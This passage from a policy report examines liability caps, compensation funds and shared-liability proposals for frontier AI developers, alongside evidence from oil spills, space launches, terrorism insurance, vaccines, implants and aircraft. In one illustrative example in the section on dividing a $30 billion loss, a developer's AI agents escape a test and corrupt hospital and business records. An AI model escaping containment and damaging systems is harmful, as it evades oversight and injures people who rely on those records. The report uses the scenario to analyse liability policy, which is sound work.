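- A supplementary fund, which about 30 countries have joined, raises it to roughly $1 billion.

Companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea pay for both funds, so the shipping industry and its customers share the cost. If claims exceed the total available, every claimant receives the same fraction of their claim. An AI scheme could divide the cost similarly, with the developer paying first and large business customers contributing to a fund that covers losses beyond the developer's share.

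### What the cap did after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked more than 100 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The 1990 Act capped liability for damages from an offshore well at $75 million but did not cap clean-up costs. BP said it would not rely on the cap, and in June 2010, under pressure from President Obama, it agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims and other costs. A federal judge found in 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent, so it would probably have lost the cap anyway.

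The Congressional Research Service reports that BP and the other responsible companies paid about $67 billion in 2018 dollars. Because they paid directly, these costs did not count towards the trust fund's limit for a single spill, then $1 billion.

The cap therefore did almost nothing to limit what BP paid. Victims did comparatively well because the company was rich and under too much political pressure to rely on the cap. A small driller that caused the same spill would have gone bankrupt long before paying everyone, with or without a cap. The trust fund's $1 billion would have covered only a small part of the shortfall.

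The rules on proof of ability to pay would have mattered more in that case. Offshore operators had to show that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the well, so companies could drill even if they could not have paid for a disaster. Regulators have since raised the cap on damages from an offshore well to about $168 million, which is still tiny compared with the cost of Deepwater Horizon. For AI, abolishing liability caps would help victims of a giant developer more than victims of a start-up, who need insurance or a fund to pay them.

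### Space launches

A company that wants to launch a rocket from the United States needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The agency estimates the launch's "maximum probable loss", which the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) describes as the largest loss that can reasonably be expected. For harm to the public, the FAA's rules include losses that have at least a one in ten million chance of happening. If the agency sets the figure at $120 million, the company must carry that much insurance or show that it could pay that amount itself.

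The law requires at most $500 million of cover for claims by the public and $100 million for damage to government property. It requires less if insurers worldwide do not offer that much at a reasonable price.

The government may cover successful claims above a launch company's required insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion today. The company remains liable for losses above that limit. Under the U.S. Code's *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, the government pays only if Congress has provided the money, and never for the company's wilful misconduct. If a court finds that claims may exceed the insurance, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. Victims who win in court could therefore have to wait for Congress to vote before the government pays.

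The launch company, its contractors and its customers must also sign mutual waivers, under which each bears its own losses. If a rocket explodes and destroys a customer's satellite, the customer cannot sue the launch company or the firm that made a faulty valve. If debris hits a family's house, the family can still sue because it signed no waiver. The U.S. Code requires the launch company's insurance to protect its contractors and customers as well, so the family does not have to find out which of them can afford to pay.

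That arrangement would help the woman who took ibuprofen with warfarin, because the frontier developer's policy would also cover the small company that built the health assistant. She could collect from that policy whichever company was to blame. But the waivers would stop a hospital that was harmed by a model from suing the developer. They would be better suited to large businesses that can insure themselves than to small ones that have to accept a developer's standard contract.

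The FAA's method would be hard to apply to AI because nobody can calculate a one-in-ten-million loss for a frontier model the way engineers can calculate where debris might fall and how many people live there. If regulators thought a model had even a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the FAA's definition would count that as a probable loss. The legal ceiling on compulsory insurance, rather than the calculation, would then determine how much cover the developer bought.

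### Terrorism insurance

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers largely stopped covering terrorism. Rebuilding in New York stalled because lenders restricted financing for uninsured projects, and large sports stadiums could not get cover, according to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters Floor Statement in Support of Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and has the government share the largest losses with them.

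The programme pays nothing until the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses for the year pass $200 million. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20% of its annual premiums for the relevant types of insurance, and the Treasury reimburses 80% of its losses above that. These terms come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)*. An insurer that collects $1 billion in these premiums and owes its customers $700 million after an attack would bear the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million. It would pay $300 million in total, and the Treasury would pay $400 million.

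Afterwards the Treasury adds a surcharge to the premiums of every insurer that sells the relevant types of commercial insurance, including those with no losses from the attack. If total losses stay below a threshold, it must recover 140% of what it paid, or $560 million in this example. Sartain (2025), in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, put that threshold at an estimated $53.9 billion. The Treasury can choose whether to recover payments for losses above it. The programme doesn't cover insured losses beyond $100 billion a year.

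The surcharge is untested because the programme has never had to pay a claim. The evidence in the programme's favour is that businesses can buy terrorism cover. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, expects that ending the programme could significantly disrupt the insurance market. The Senate voted in September 2026 to extend the programme to 2034, and the House agreed on December 8, sending the bill to the president (Hemenway, 2026, *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*).

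An industry lobbyist told Hemenway that terrorists keep changing their tactics and that no insurer can model this alone. Insurers face a similar problem with criminals who misuse AI, and perhaps with AI agents. But the terrorism programme would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because no person was trying to coerce the public or the government. The programme also helps only businesses that bought insurance, and it doesn't make whoever caused the harm pay.

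### Making AI developers answer for one another

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier AI developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to share the rest. Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, based the idea on the state associations that protect customers of failed insurers by collecting money from the surviving ones.

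Shared liability would give developers a financial reason to care about their competitors' safety. Suppose one developer's agents have a 1% chance each year of causing damage that exceeds the developer's resources by $20 billion. The expected shortfall is $200 million a year, so a competitor that has to cover 30% of it would pay an average of $60 million a year. If that competitor has a monitoring tool that would halve the risk, sharing the tool would save it an average of $30 million a year. Today it would gain little by giving the tool to a rival, and might lose a competitive advantage.

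Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on minimum practices and paying for outside audits. They might also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and offer better terms to members with stronger safeguards. Friedman argues that developers could do this faster than regulators because developers know more about the technology.

But they know less about each other. A developer may keep its most worrying test results secret, especially from competitors, who cannot leave the scheme if it refuses to cooperate. Shared liability would probably work better if the law required each developer to allow independent audits and give the other members at least a summary of the results.

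Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests estimating that risk from the developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These measure how much harm a developer might do but not how careful it is, so two developers of the same size would owe the same share even if one tested its models far more thoroughly. Audit results would be a better measure of care.

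Another weakness is that developers would pay after a catastrophe under Friedman's scheme, whereas the oil fund collects money before a spill. By then, customers might have abandoned AI products and investors might have sold shares in every developer, leaving even those that did not cause the catastrophe less able to pay. A levy collected in advance would reduce this danger but tie up money that developers could have spent on research or safety.

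The scheme also depends on the underlying liability law, as Friedman acknowledges. The pool covers only damages that a developer owes, so under a negligence rule it would pay nothing to the victims of a careful developer. If developers were strictly liable for catastrophes, the pool would cover these victims too.

### Dividing a $30 billion loss

Suppose a frontier developer's agents escape from a test and corrupt the records of thousands of hospitals and businesses, causing $30 billion in damage. A court holds the developer liable for all of it. Its insurer pays $1 billion, and the developer sells everything it owns to pay another $9 billion. An industry pool with a legal limit pays $10 billion more.

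The last $10 billion remains unpaid. A clinic that lost $90,000 would have received $30,000 without the pool and receives $60,000 with it. Whether it gets the other $30,000 depends on which scheme lawmakers copied for the top layer:

- **US oil spills:** The victims bear the last $10 billion. The pool in this example is already far more generous than the real oil fund, which would stop at $1.5 billion.
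- **International tanker spills:** The victims bear it, and each receives two-thirds of a proven claim.
- **Space launches:** Taxpayers cover about $4 billion if Congress votes for the money, and the victims bear the other $6 billion.
- **Terrorism:** If the victims have insurance that covers the damage and their insurers have already met their deductibles, the Treasury pays $8 billion and the insurers pay $2 billion. The Treasury then recovers $11.2 billion through the surcharge, so businesses across the country bear most of the cost.
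- **Friedman's proposal:** The other developers bear it, because Friedman sets no limit on what they owe together. The victims bear only what those developers cannot pay.

The order of the layers matters as well as their size. In the space scheme, the government's layer comes after the insurance and before the company's own assets. If the agents had caused only $5 billion in damage, the insurer would have paid $1 billion, taxpayers could have paid the other $4 billion, and the developer would have kept its entire $9 billion. An AI law that put the state's layer last would make the developer use its own money before taxpayers paid anything.

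| Question | US oil spills | International tanker spills | Space launches | Terrorism insurance | Friedman's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms does it cover? | Clean-up, natural resource damage and economic losses | Pollution damage from tankers | Injury and property damage from licensed launches | Insured business losses from certified attacks | Catastrophic damages that the responsible developer cannot pay |
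| Who pays? | The responsible company, then the fund | The shipowner, then companies that receive oil | The company's insurer, then perhaps taxpayers | Insurers and the Treasury, then policyholders | The responsible developer, then the others |
| Must the victim prove fault? | No | No | Depends on the claim | No | Depends on the underlying law |
| How does the victim show cause? | With evidence, to the company, fund or court | With evidence, to the insurer, fund or court | With evidence, in court | By showing that the policy covers the loss | With evidence, in court |
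| Is there a ceiling, and who pays above it? | Caps on most liability and $1.5 billion per spill from the fund; nobody | Roughly $1 billion where all three tiers apply; nobody | About $4 billion above the insurance; the company | $100 billion a year; nobody | None proposed |
| Can victims still sue? | Yes | Yes, mainly the shipowner | Yes, unless they signed a waiver | Yes, whoever was responsible | Yes |

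### Careful firms, taxpayers and collusion

Careful developers can reasonably object that a pool makes them pay for careless ones. Worse, a developer might take more risks if it expected its competitors to cover part of the damage. Friedman answers that other developers would normally pay only after the responsible one had run out of money, so carelessness would still ruin it. Lawmakers might make exceptions for a company whose collapse would set back safety research or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its technology. Friedman suggests treating the other developers' payments in such cases as loans for the rescued company to repay.

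This answers the worry about incentives better than the complaint about fairness. A bankrupt developer cannot repay anything, so careful developers would lose money through no fault of their own. But someone has to bear the loss, and the victims are not to blame either. The careful developers at least profit from the same technology and have some chance of influencing how their competitors use it.

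The government's layer draws a similar complaint, because a company that does not pay for its largest risks receives a subsidy. *Space Launch Risk Redux*, from the economic research institute Resources for the Future, describes taxpayers as carrying part of launch companies' liability. Congress created that protection in 1988 to encourage a young industry. Lawmakers have extended it many times, most recently through September 2028, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification*. The terrorism programme was also meant to be temporary, lasting three years, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) finds little sign of progress towards a private replacement.

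Supporters can point out that the subsidy can shrink. Congress has reduced the government's exposure by raising terrorism insurers' deductible from 7% of premiums in 2003 to 20%. The surcharge should also recover more than the Treasury spends, except after the largest attacks. Space launches have a special justification because two treaties make the United States liable to other countries for damage from launches it is responsible for, even when a private company carries them out. No comparable treaty makes a government pay for its AI companies' mistakes.

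The government would probably pay something after an AI catastrophe even if it hadn't promised to. A formal backstop lets it charge for that protection beforehand. If the state covers the last $10 billion of a loss and has a 0.5% chance each year of paying all of it, a fair charge is $50 million a year. The charge would be only as accurate as the risk estimate, and experts can disagree widely about such estimates, as they do about escaped pathogens. But even a rough charge would be better for taxpayers than free protection.

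Pooling could also encourage collusion. Developers that met to discuss safety could agree to raise prices or delay their best models. They could also write standards that only the largest companies could afford to meet. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under American competition law, under which courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Congress could exempt these agreements to remove doubt.

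A broad exemption would be risky because developers could make the same agreement for safety or out of self-interest. If five developers postpone a dangerous model for six months, they may be protecting the public, but they also get six more months to sell their existing products. Congress could require developers to publish such agreements and get a competition regulator's approval, and could exclude any agreement on prices from the exemption.

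Developers might also work together against victims. At present, a competitor has little reason to help a careless developer escape liability, and the competitor's engineers may be the best expert witnesses against that developer. But under Friedman's scheme, every developer would save money if the court decided that AI had not caused the harm. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring developers to preserve their records and give them to an independent investigator after any incident large enough to involve the pool.

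## Does liability drive useful products away, and does protection make them less safe?

Supporters of the childhood vaccine and pandemic medicine models predict that companies facing too many injury claims will withdraw useful products or never develop them. Supporters of lawsuits predict that companies protected from claims will take less care. Both could be right, and economists have tested both predictions on vaccines, medical implants, drugs and small aircraft, mostly by looking at what happened when the law or the risk of being sued changed.

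### The price of the whooping cough vaccine

The best evidence on price comes from comparing DTP with DT, a nearly identical vaccine without the disputed pertussis component. That component costs almost nothing to add, and in 1975 a dose of DTP cost 76 cents and a dose of DT 74 cents. The prices stayed close until 1982, when lawsuits over the pertussis component began to rise sharply and the price of DTP rose with them. *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (Manning, 1994) treats the price gap as the cost of liability and concludes that it made up as much as 90% of the price of DTP. *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (Philipson, Sun and Goldman, 2010) puts the share at nearly 96% in 1986, when the gap was widest.

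This comparison rules out general inflation and most changes in production costs, which would have raised both prices. But it probably overstates the cost of liability. Two of the three American makers of DTP had withdrawn by then, and a company with little competition can charge more. If lawsuits helped drive those makers out, the extra profit is partly an effect of liability, but it wasn't needed to pay claims.

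The price of DTP fell after the VICP began in 1988. Philipson and colleagues found that makers were charging 34% less for it by 1995, excluding the vaccine tax, while the price of DT rose slightly. The prices of the measles and mumps vaccines, which also carried a high risk of lawsuits, fell by 31% and 22%.

According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, Lederle cut its list price for DTP from $11.40 a dose in 1986 to $5.41, and credited the decline in lawsuits and the new programme. Buyers saved less than this because they also paid a tax, which Congress at first set for each vaccine to match its expected injury costs. The tax was $4.56 a dose for DTP and 6 cents for DT. With the tax, a dose of DTP still cost $9.97, 13% less than in 1986. Families now paid into a compensation fund much of what they had been paying for lawsuits.

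High prices may also have kept children from getting vaccinated. Manning (1996) estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunized with the DTP and polio vaccines by about 1 million. If that is even roughly right, this was a serious harm that no court would have counted when awarding damages to an injured child.

The evidence that lawsuits drove manufacturers away is weaker. Apolinsky and Van Detta thought high production costs and low profits mattered more. During the crisis, the National Academies' *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) noted that few people had tried to measure the liability problem. Protection also did not bring back a market with many manufacturers, since most routine childhood vaccines still had only one or two in 2011.

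Investors seemed to value vaccines more after the 1986 Act. DeLong (2017), in *Can 'delitigation' transform an industry?*, examined how share prices moved when companies won licences for 117 vaccines between 1940 and 2013, and found that prices responded more favourably to licences granted after the Act. But the response to the same companies' other new drugs, which the Act did not protect, also improved, so something besides liability may have changed.

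### New vaccines and medical implants

Liability could also discourage companies from developing new products. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied three policies that made vaccines more profitable: the 1986 Act's protection from lawsuits, a 1991 federal recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for flu vaccination. The number of clinical trials of new vaccines for the affected diseases rose 2.5-fold.

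This result gives only limited support for immunity, because two of the three policies increased sales and did not change liability. Finkelstein's work shows that vaccine makers respond to expected profits, which depend on liability among other things. For several diseases, Finkelstein judged the extra research to be socially wasteful, though there was little of it. In one case, the benefits of the extra research were larger than the direct benefits of vaccinating more people.

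Medical implants are the clearest case of lawsuits holding back innovation. In the 1980s a small Texas company, Vitek, made jaw implants with Teflon that it bought from DuPont. Many of the implants broke apart and damaged patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so the patients sued DuPont, which had earned a few cents from each implant. DuPont won nearly every case but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. DuPont and other large chemical companies then stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

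Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured the effect of this scare by comparing technologies it affected with similar ones it did not. They found a large fall in implant innovation but no significant change in patents for the polymers. This makes sense given that implants were a tiny part of the polymer business. Suppliers could leave the implant market while losing little revenue, but implant makers could not easily do without them.

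Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which lets a supplier leave a lawsuit early unless it also made or sold the implant, or delivered material that did not meet the buyer's specifications. Patients can still sue the implant's maker. Galasso and Luo's result is a good argument for a law like this, but they measured the damage from the scare, not how much of it the law repaired. Implant makers had also had several years to find other suppliers by 1998, which makes the law's effect hard to isolate.

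Ordinary lawsuits over medical devices seem to do less damage. Galasso and Luo's second study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), combined records of lawsuits against leading device companies with records of their new products. Companies introduced fewer new products in a device category during litigation over it, whether or not they were defendants. They did not slow down in other categories or apply for fewer patents. The products they introduced later had fewer and milder reported adverse events, so they may have spent some of the delay making the devices safer. Because the study covers leading companies, it provides little evidence about whether a start-up would have survived the same lawsuits.

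A moderate amount of liability may even increase research. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, studied American manufacturers in the early 1980s. At the average level of liability costs in their sample, liability raised research and development spending relative to the size of the business by 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as expected if companies were looking for safer designs. At very high liability costs, the effect turned negative. But industries with dangerous products may do more research for other reasons, and statistical adjustment cannot entirely remove that problem.

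The most careful overview for prescription drugs, Garber's *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* (2013), concludes that almost all the plausible examples of lost products and higher prices came before 1990. Probably the best known is Bendectin, a morning sickness drug whose maker withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, although studies did not show that it caused them. American women had no approved replacement until 2013. Mass lawsuits continued after 1990 without causing a widespread loss of drugs. Merck, for example, agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to people who had heart attacks or strokes after taking its painkiller Vioxx, and it remains one of the world's largest drug companies.

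### Small aircraft before and after 1994

American companies sold about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Their annual liability costs rose from $24 million in the late 1970s to more than $200 million in the mid-1980s. Aircraft last for decades, so a company could face a lawsuit over a plane it had built in the 1940s. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes and promised to start again if Congress changed the law.

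The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most lawsuits against the maker of a small aircraft once it was 18 years old. People can still sue if the maker knowingly concealed a problem from the FAA, if they were on the ground or being flown as medical patients, or if the maker had given a warranty, according to AVweb's *GARA*. Cessna kept its promise to resume making piston aircraft, and sales roughly tripled by 2000. Kister's *General Aviation Revitalization Act* credited the law with the industry's recovery.

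The timing suggests that liability was only one cause of the decline in aircraft sales. Annual sales had already fallen below 3,000 by 1983, before liability costs peaked, during a period of recession, expensive fuel and high interest rates. The recovery also coincided with a long economic boom, and it brought sales back to less than a sixth of their 1978 level. When General Aviation News asked for its article *The bottom line* (2005) how much liability added to the price of an aircraft, even the manufacturers' association had no figure and said it was looking for one.

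The 1994 Act also produced some of the best evidence on safety, because it removed the manufacturer's liability when each aircraft reached a fixed age. If a fuel valve fails on a 17-year-old plane and kills the owner, his family can sue the manufacturer, but if it fails a year later, they usually cannot. The manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it built long ago, so any change in the accident rate at that point must come mainly from owners, pilots and mechanics.

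Helland and Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that ending aircraft manufacturers' liability reduced the probability of an accident. In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok put the reduction at about 13.6% and attributed it largely to modest changes in how much people flew and how they flew. Pilots apparently took more care when their families could no longer collect from the manufacturer.

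This is a real but narrow benefit of limiting liability. Owners who avoid accidents by flying less gain less than if they flew more safely, because they also lose the flights. The study also cannot show whether limiting liability makes manufacturers design new planes less carefully, since they are still liable for a plane's first 18 years. Pilots can also reduce their own risk in ways that passengers and people under the flight path cannot.

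### When doctors and drug makers share the blame

State tort reforms have let researchers compare many places with more and less liability, but the results conflict. Zabinski and Black's *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022) found that some kinds of non-fatal injury to hospital patients became more common after states capped pain and suffering damages in malpractice cases. Rubin and Shepherd's *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007) found fewer accidental deaths, excluding those in motor vehicles, in states with such caps. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that lower liability costs make medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, and that people who expect less compensation take more care.

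The hospital study is more convincing on deterrence than the study of accidental deaths because it looks at injuries that the people with less liability could have prevented. Accidental deaths include drownings and falls at home, many of which have nothing to do with a product or a professional. But the hospital findings may not apply to drug makers or AI developers, because they sell the same product in every state, while a hospital treats patients locally.

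*Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) examines how this difference affects prescription drugs. A patient injured by a drug often sues both the maker and the doctor. If the state allows large punitive damages, the patient's lawyer can gain most by getting the doctor to testify that the maker's warning was inadequate, and may drop or reduce the claim against the doctor in return. Higher liability for the maker can therefore mean lower liability for the doctor. Consistent with this, the paper found that doctors paid 13% to 14% more in medication-error cases when their state capped punitive damages.

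The researchers then looked at prescriptions for more than 1,200 drugs from 1997 to 2007, when six states introduced caps on punitive damages that applied to product liability and two repealed them. Greater liability for drug makers increased prescribing by more than 20% in states that did not cap doctors' malpractice damages, but had no significant effect in states that did. A drug maker sells the same pill nationwide, so one state's law hardly affects its decisions, but the law can affect the doctors who practise there.

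Critics of product liability could easily overstate this result. The researchers measured prescriptions, not side effects, and an extra prescription may help or harm a patient. Only a few states changed their laws. The size of the effect also depends on the statistical adjustments; without them, the increase was only 7.4%. The study is more useful as a warning that one company's liability can change how carefully another behaves.

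*PLIVA v. Mensing*, which ended most lawsuits over generic drugs' warnings in 2011, should have been an even better test. Brand-name makers remained liable for the same drugs with the same labels, so researchers could compare patient safety in the two groups before and after the ruling. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. *Who (if Anyone) Should be Liable for Injuries from Generic Drugs?* (Friedman and Wickelgren, 2017) compares four possible liability rules, but only in a theoretical model of competition and safety research.

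In 2013, the FDA proposed letting generic drug makers update their own warnings, which would have exposed them to lawsuits again. It argued that the threat of liability is an important reason for companies to monitor their drugs' safety. It dropped the proposal in 2018 after strong opposition from the industry.

Much of the argument was about cost. In his estimate, the economist Alex Brill counted generic makers' extra liability insurance as a new cost to society. Synapse Energy Economics' *The True Costs of Generic Drug Regulation* disputed this. The objection is sound where compensation is concerned, because an injury costs just as much when the patient bears the cost alone, so only the legal and administrative expenses are new. In *The Sky Is Not Falling*, the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform checked the top generic companies' financial reports and found that none mentioned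 the FDA's proposal, although the reports discussed many lawsuits.

### Vaccine safety after 1986

The Heritage Foundation (2025) argues that the 1986 Act removed manufacturers' economic incentive to make vaccines safe. The evidence on how vaccine safety changed after the Act is thin and contradictory.

Philipson and colleagues compared reports of adverse events for five childhood vaccines introduced before the VICP and eight introduced after it. The older vaccines averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 children in the recommended age groups, and the newer ones averaged 9.3. The difference was not statistically significant, so they concluded only that protection had not led to more dangerous vaccines. *Is "Delitigation" Associated with a Change in Product Safety?* (DeLong, 2017) instead concluded that safety deteriorates when people can no longer sue.

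Reports of adverse events are a poor basis for either conclusion. Manufacturers, doctors and parents send them in, and nobody has to establish that the vaccine caused the problem. DTaP, which replaced DTP in the 1990s, is a safer version of the same vaccine, but in the figures used by Philipson and colleagues it has 8.4 reports per 100,000 children and DTP has 4.4. This is the one comparison where the safer vaccine is known. Comparing old vaccines with new ones also means comparing vaccines for different diseases, given at different ages.

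Individual cases don't settle the matter. DTaP reached American children after the Act protected its makers, so manufacturers can improve a vaccine without the threat of design lawsuits. But Japan had been using vaccines of this type since 1981, and American companies began developing their own when DTP lawsuits were at their height.

The history of rotavirus vaccines gives more support to the majority in *Bruesewitz*, which trusted federal agencies to keep vaccines safe. In 1999, federal monitoring linked the first rotavirus vaccine to a dangerous bowel obstruction, and the maker withdrew it about a year after its approval. Companies tested each of the next two in more than 60,000 infants before the FDA approved them.

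Philipson and colleagues offer a reason why protection might do little harm in this market. If a regulator already requires more safety than the threat of lawsuits would produce, lawsuits raise the price, like a tax, without improving safety. They limit this argument to cases where a public agency oversees the same conduct, and say that reducing liability without such an agency could make people worse off. No agency oversees the design of frontier models in this way, so their account of vaccines gives no reason to conclude that immunity for AI developers would be harmless.

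### Would liability drive frontier developers away?

Vaccine makers left a small market with low profits. Lederle estimated the claims it faced at 200 times its annual DTP sales. For a frontier developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same ratio would mean $10 trillion in claims. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly to build and run data centres. They have signed leases lasting up to 30 years, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected injury claims to force them out of AI.

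However, the companies made these commitments when few courts had ruled on AI injuries, so the commitments may not reflect what a strict liability law would cost. The money is also hard to get back, and a company that has already built a data centre will keep using it even if liability makes AI much less profitable than it hoped. The spending is good evidence that the largest companies will stay in the market under roughly the present rules, but it doesn't show which products they will offer.

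Large developers are more likely to drop particular uses than to leave the market. DuPont kept selling Teflon to other customers but restricted sales to implant makers. A frontier AI developer could likewise keep selling its model but forbid medical uses in its terms of service. Suppose it earns $500,000 a year from start-ups that build medical tools and expects lawsuits over those tools to cost it $2 million a year. It would save money by forbidding medical uses, and patients would lose the tools even if the tools did far more good than harm.

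A law like the one that protects implant suppliers would remove this problem but would suit AI badly. DuPont sold a standard material and did not design the jaw implants. A frontier model often performs most of a medical tool's tasks, and its developer may be the only company that can correct a dangerous error. The developer should be able to leave the case when a start-up ignored its instructions or connected the model to faulty patient records. But if the model itself made the dosing error, the law would shield the company best able to prevent the injury.

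Liability is a heavier burden for small developers than for large ones. If the minimum premium for a medical AI company is $400,000 a year, it takes 20% of revenue from a start-up with $2 million in sales but 0.002% from a developer with $20 billion. Viscusi and Moore's results suggest that very high liability costs reduce research, and small companies would reach that level first. Lawmakers can reduce this burden by limiting strict liability to frontier developers, as the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill does, or by pooling small companies' insurance. Protecting every developer from liability in order to help the small ones would mostly benefit the large ones.

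Liability's effect on open-weight releases is the hardest to predict. A company that gives a model away earns little from each user, and cannot correct the model or watch for misuse once people have downloaded it. Like aircraft, its models also stay in use for years. Liability would therefore make it reluctant to release weights. But Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could encourage releases, because a victim may be unable to prove which model an attacker ran. The net effect depends largely on whether investigators learn to trace an attack back to a model. The studies of vaccines, implants and aircraft don't help predict this, because everyone knew who had made those products.

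### Would protection make developers careless?

The case for expecting liability protection to reduce care is stronger for AI than for vaccines, partly because AI has no equivalent of the FDA. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a review of the evidence for frontier AI, notes that companies tend to take too little care when customers cannot see how safe a product is, which leaves room for liability to make them more careful. Users of an AI model can see that it is fast or helpful, but not that it would assist one poisoner in every million conversations, and third parties whose computers it attacks never chose to use it.

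According to the same review, greater liability has sometimes had little or no effect on product safety. Garber could not say whether the benefits of drug liability exceed its costs, but he concluded that liability for hiding safety information from the FDA or doctors tends to discourage companies from hiding it. This would be the most useful effect to reproduce in AI, because developers hold most of the evidence about their models' dangers.

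The aircraft and prescription studies suggest a different concern, that making developers pay could make their customers careless. A hospital that expects the developer to pay for a model's mistakes has less reason to check its answers. This is a good reason to divide liability according to what each company could have prevented, but a poor reason to protect developers completely, because the doctors in the prescription study became more cautious due to bearing more of the risk, not because the drugs were safer.

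### How to recognize a chilling effect in AI

Researchers could test whether liability is holding back AI by comparing products that a new law affects with similar products that it does not, as Galasso and Luo did for implants. Complaints from developers would not be enough, because companies have an interest in predicting disaster, as the dispute over generic drugs showed.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon make it possible to test whether liability discourages AI developers from releasing products, because only individuals, not companies, can claim under it. If it does, developers can be expected to delay or withdraw health and companionship chatbots in Europe, but not tools that companies use to write software. Comparing these two kinds of product within Europe would avoid much of the distortion in a simple comparison with the United States, since developers already delay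 European launches for other reasons, including privacy law and the AI Act.

Researchers could also collect several kinds of evidence before and after any American law takes effect:

- the uses that developers forbid in their contracts, especially in medicine, law and finance;
- how often models refuse a fixed set of useful questions, such as safe doses of common medicines;
- what start-ups pay for liability insurance, as a share of revenue, and how many cannot buy it;
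- the number of new companies and open-weight releases in risky fields, compared with safer ones;
- what developers tell their investors about liability, since misleading investors carries legal penalties.

Studies of AI liability would also need to measure injuries. If a developer withdraws a companion chatbot after a strict liability law passes, the withdrawal might deprive lonely people of something useful, or it might prevent the harm the law was meant to prevent. Galasso and Luo could tell a harmful delay from a useful one only because they had data on the safety of the devices that came afterwards. Frontier AI has no comparable public record of injuries, so without better incident reporting, supporters and opponents of strict liability could both cite the same withdrawal as proof that they were right.

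## Do compensation schemes pay the people they were built for?

If a law protects companies from lawsuits and offers a fund instead, injured people depend on the fund for compensation. The United States has two such funds for vaccine injuries, both run by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). The VICP has paid half of the people whose petitions it has decided since 1988. The CICP, which compensates people who cannot sue because of the PREP Act, has found only 1.5% of its COVID-19 claims eligible.

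### How often the VICP pays

By August 1, 2026, the VICP had decided 26,670 petitions, compensating 13,310 and dismissing 13,360, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics*. It had paid out about $5.6 billion. The programme has compensated a higher share of recent petitions, 74% of those filed from 2006 to 2024 and since decided.

Part of the gap comes from fiscal years 2011 and 2012, when the programme dismissed 4,342 petitions, almost a third of all dismissals in its history. Most belonged to the Omnibus Autism Proceeding, in which the special masters grouped more than 5,000 petitions from families who believed that vaccines had caused their children's autism. New petitions of all kinds rose from 215 in 2001 to 2,592 in 2003. The special masters heard six test cases. As Science Feedback explains, the families blamed thimerosal (a preservative containing mercury), the measles, mumps and rubella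 vaccine, or both together. The special masters rejected all six claims in 2009 and 2010, in line with large studies that found no link, and then dismissed most of the other petitions.

Excluding those two years raises the share of petitions paid since 1988 only to 59%. Most of the remaining gap dates from the 1990s, when the programme was working through thousands of petitions about vaccinations given before it opened. It has dismissed 2,711 of the 3,986 petitions over DTP, the vaccine at issue in the lawsuits that led to the 1986 Act.

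HRSA's all-time table also lists 5,421 dismissals under the chickenpox vaccine. This is almost certainly a labelling error, since its other table lists only 33 for petitions filed from 2006 to 2024. The dismissed petitions probably named no particular vaccine, like many autism petitions.

### Who the VICP pays now

Congress created the VICP for children, but adults now file nearly all the claims. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counted 1,869 new petitions between June 2024 and November 2025, and only 111 involved minors. This is mainly because the programme began covering flu vaccines in 2005. Flu vaccines account for three quarters of the people it has paid on petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, many of whom had a shoulder injured by a badly placed needle. The average award fell from about $700,000 in the 1990s to about $130,000 in fiscal years 2023 to 2025.

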